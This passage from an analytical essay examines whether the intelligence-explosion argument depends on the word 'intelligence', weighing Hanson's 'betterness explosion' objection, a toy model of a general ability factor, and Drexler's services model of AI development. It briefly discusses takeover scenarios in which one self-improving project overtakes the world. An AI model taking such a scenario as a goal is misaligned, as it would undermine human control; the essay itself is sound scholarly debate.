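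The economist Robin Hanson raised a harder problem in his 2011 essay "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone who discovers a grand theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve himself and then the theory, and after a few rounds is so much better at everything that he can take over the world. Hardly anyone would worry about this, because "better" covers too many unrelated things for one theory to improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that a bundle of abilities need not improve itself as if it were one thing. He and Hanania returned to the theme in a later podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*.

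An obvious reply is that human abilities are correlated. Muehlhauser quotes a passage from Hanson's *The Age of Em* that lists a common IQ factor among the points believers in a sudden explosion rely on. But Hanson argues that such a factor would appear even if the parts of the mind varied independently, because most tasks use many parts.

Suppose a mind has 100 parts whose quality varies independently from person to person. Each task uses 50 of them, chosen at random, and a person's performance is the average quality of those 50. Any two tasks then share about 25 parts, so performance on them correlates at about 0.5. A psychologist who tested people on many such tasks would find a strong general factor.

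But no single part would affect every task. Making one part better by one standard deviation would raise performance by about a seventh of a standard deviation on the half of the tasks that use it, and would not affect the rest. Raising performance on every task by a full standard deviation would require improving parts throughout the mind. A general factor in test scores, whether in people or AI models, is therefore compatible with Hanson's view.

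It is equally compatible with the opposite view, as *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* illustrates with physical strength. Strong arms tend to go with strong legs because testosterone and steroids make all muscles grow, athletes try to strengthen their whole bodies, and arm and leg muscles are similar and belong to the same body. Nobody has a separate organ of strength, but steroids strengthen many muscles at once. So an ability can be a bundle of separate abilities and still have a common cause that people can act on.

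Deep learning has turned out to have some causes of this kind. According to the same passage from *The Age of Em*, believers in a sudden explosion expect one team to discover a very powerful set of innovations in AI design and keep it secret long enough to get far ahead. The transformer is probably the closest thing to such a discovery so far. It improved AI at translation, programming and many other tasks, but its inventors at Google published it, and their rivals built on it. This supports both the idea that one discovery can improve much of the bundle and Hanson's doubt that one team would keep the benefit to itself.

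The restated argument avoids only part of Hanson's objection. *G* doesn't have to include every mental task, but designing deep-learning systems also combines different tasks, including preparing data, writing code, choosing experiments and judging results. If AI improves some of these much more than others, the overall skill may not improve in proportion.

Hanson's main target, however, is a local explosion, in which one small project overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. He asks why better software would help that project so much more than everyone else. He accepts that smarter machines may make the whole economy grow much faster. If *G* is the skill of the AI industry as a whole, the generalised argument requires only that kind of growth, and no single project has to pull ahead.

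### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how an explosion could happen without any single intelligent system driving it. He thinks of AI as a set of services, such as translating text, recognising images or designing aircraft. Existing services can help develop new ones.

Drexler's argument for acceleration starts from the assumption that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will automate and speed up those parts too, which brings further advances. He calls the resulting improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

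A program that translates documents, for example, doesn't have to contain the machinery for making better ones. A separate development process can collect experience from many copies, train an improved version, test it and release it. Drexler argues that a system that rewrites itself would be harder to build than this and would offer no extra benefit, so it is not on the shortest route to an explosion. His examples of automation already under way were modest. They included programs that searched for better network designs, but only within a range that people had defined. He expected AI research to keep depending on human insight for some time.

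In Chalmers's terms, *G* here belongs to the development process as a whole, and the process produces each *H* through *H′*, by building a service that has *H*. This also partly answers Hanson, because improvements in many places can speed one another up even if there is no single place to improve AI.

Drexler's argument doesn't establish strict tracking, though. He says his model needs no assumption about how quickly or in what order tasks become automated. That makes the model hard to refute, but it also means we can't use it to predict whether the gains will shrink. A development process could automate all its tasks and still make smaller and smaller gains.

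He also keeps some generality. His subtitle is *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, and the most important service is the one that develops new services. If that service worked for any task people gave it, it would be a common cause behind every *H*, even though no single system had all the abilities.

A superb process for developing skills would be a weaker cause than general intelligence in one respect, because someone would still have to decide which skills to develop. Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. Even a perfectly general learning method would only make each skill possible, since nobody has enough time, information and computing power to learn everything. A world with such a process might have brilliant medical services and hopeless diplomatic ones simply because customers paid for the medical ones.

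Current AI fits some parts of this picture better than others. Drexler wrote just before large language models became important, and a single model now does many jobs that he might have assigned to separate services. This makes a shared cause inside the systems more plausible than it looked in 2019. But companies still mostly develop a model and then release it as a product, and improving it involves many people, tools and AI agents.

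### Idle word, shorthand or cause?

Whether the argument can do without the word "intelligence" depends on what the word contributes. It might add nothing, in which case we can delete it. It might be shorthand for the empirical claim that many abilities rise together. Or it might name something that causes them to rise together and that the argument needs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, treats "intelligence" as a convenient label. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, says our concern should be the power autonomous machines could have. It calls "intelligence" "as good a term as any" for power that doesn't depend on physical strength or particular surroundings. It then uses Chalmers's example of programming ability to explain how an explosion might happen.

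The label is harmless as long as the argument stays with programming. But power of this kind also includes science, persuasion and strategy. Concluding that all of these abilities will explode because programming ability does requires Chalmers's other premise, that each of them correlates with programming ability. Using a single word for all of them makes that premise easy to overlook.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* goes further and argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" inconsistently, and that this "fatally undermines his core argument". We can test any argument for this mistake by replacing the word with a named ability wherever it appears. If the word has to mean skill at AI design in one premise and skill at strategy in the next, the argument needs a further premise to connect them, and using one word for both abilities hides that gap.

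The word "intelligence" is useful as shorthand and probably accurate for today's models, whose scores on different tests largely rise and fall together. But the argument requires *H* to keep rising along the whole chain of successors, and correlations among present systems can't guarantee that.

A common cause would give us a reason to expect this only if it met two conditions. First, we would have to identify it without looking at the test scores it is supposed to explain. A doctor can measure testosterone without asking anyone to lift a weight, but saying that abilities rise together because intelligence rises may only redescribe the scores. Second, better AI designers would have to be able to increase it with the resources they already have. Model size meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it rises mainly because companies buy more computers.

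More general training methods are a better candidate. A skilled designer might find a method that makes a network learn almost any subject more efficiently, and other people could test it on new subjects to see how general it is. Such a method would be the kind of common cause the argument needs. Its effect would be a fact about how networks learn, and we wouldn't have to call it "intelligence".

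The argument that *G* will explode doesn't need the word "intelligence", and neither does the argument for any particular *H* that has its own evidence. The word matters when people conclude that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything at about the same time, because that conclusion needs either a common cause or a long list of separate links. Arguing for each link separately takes longer, but an exception such as wisdom then counts against only one of them.
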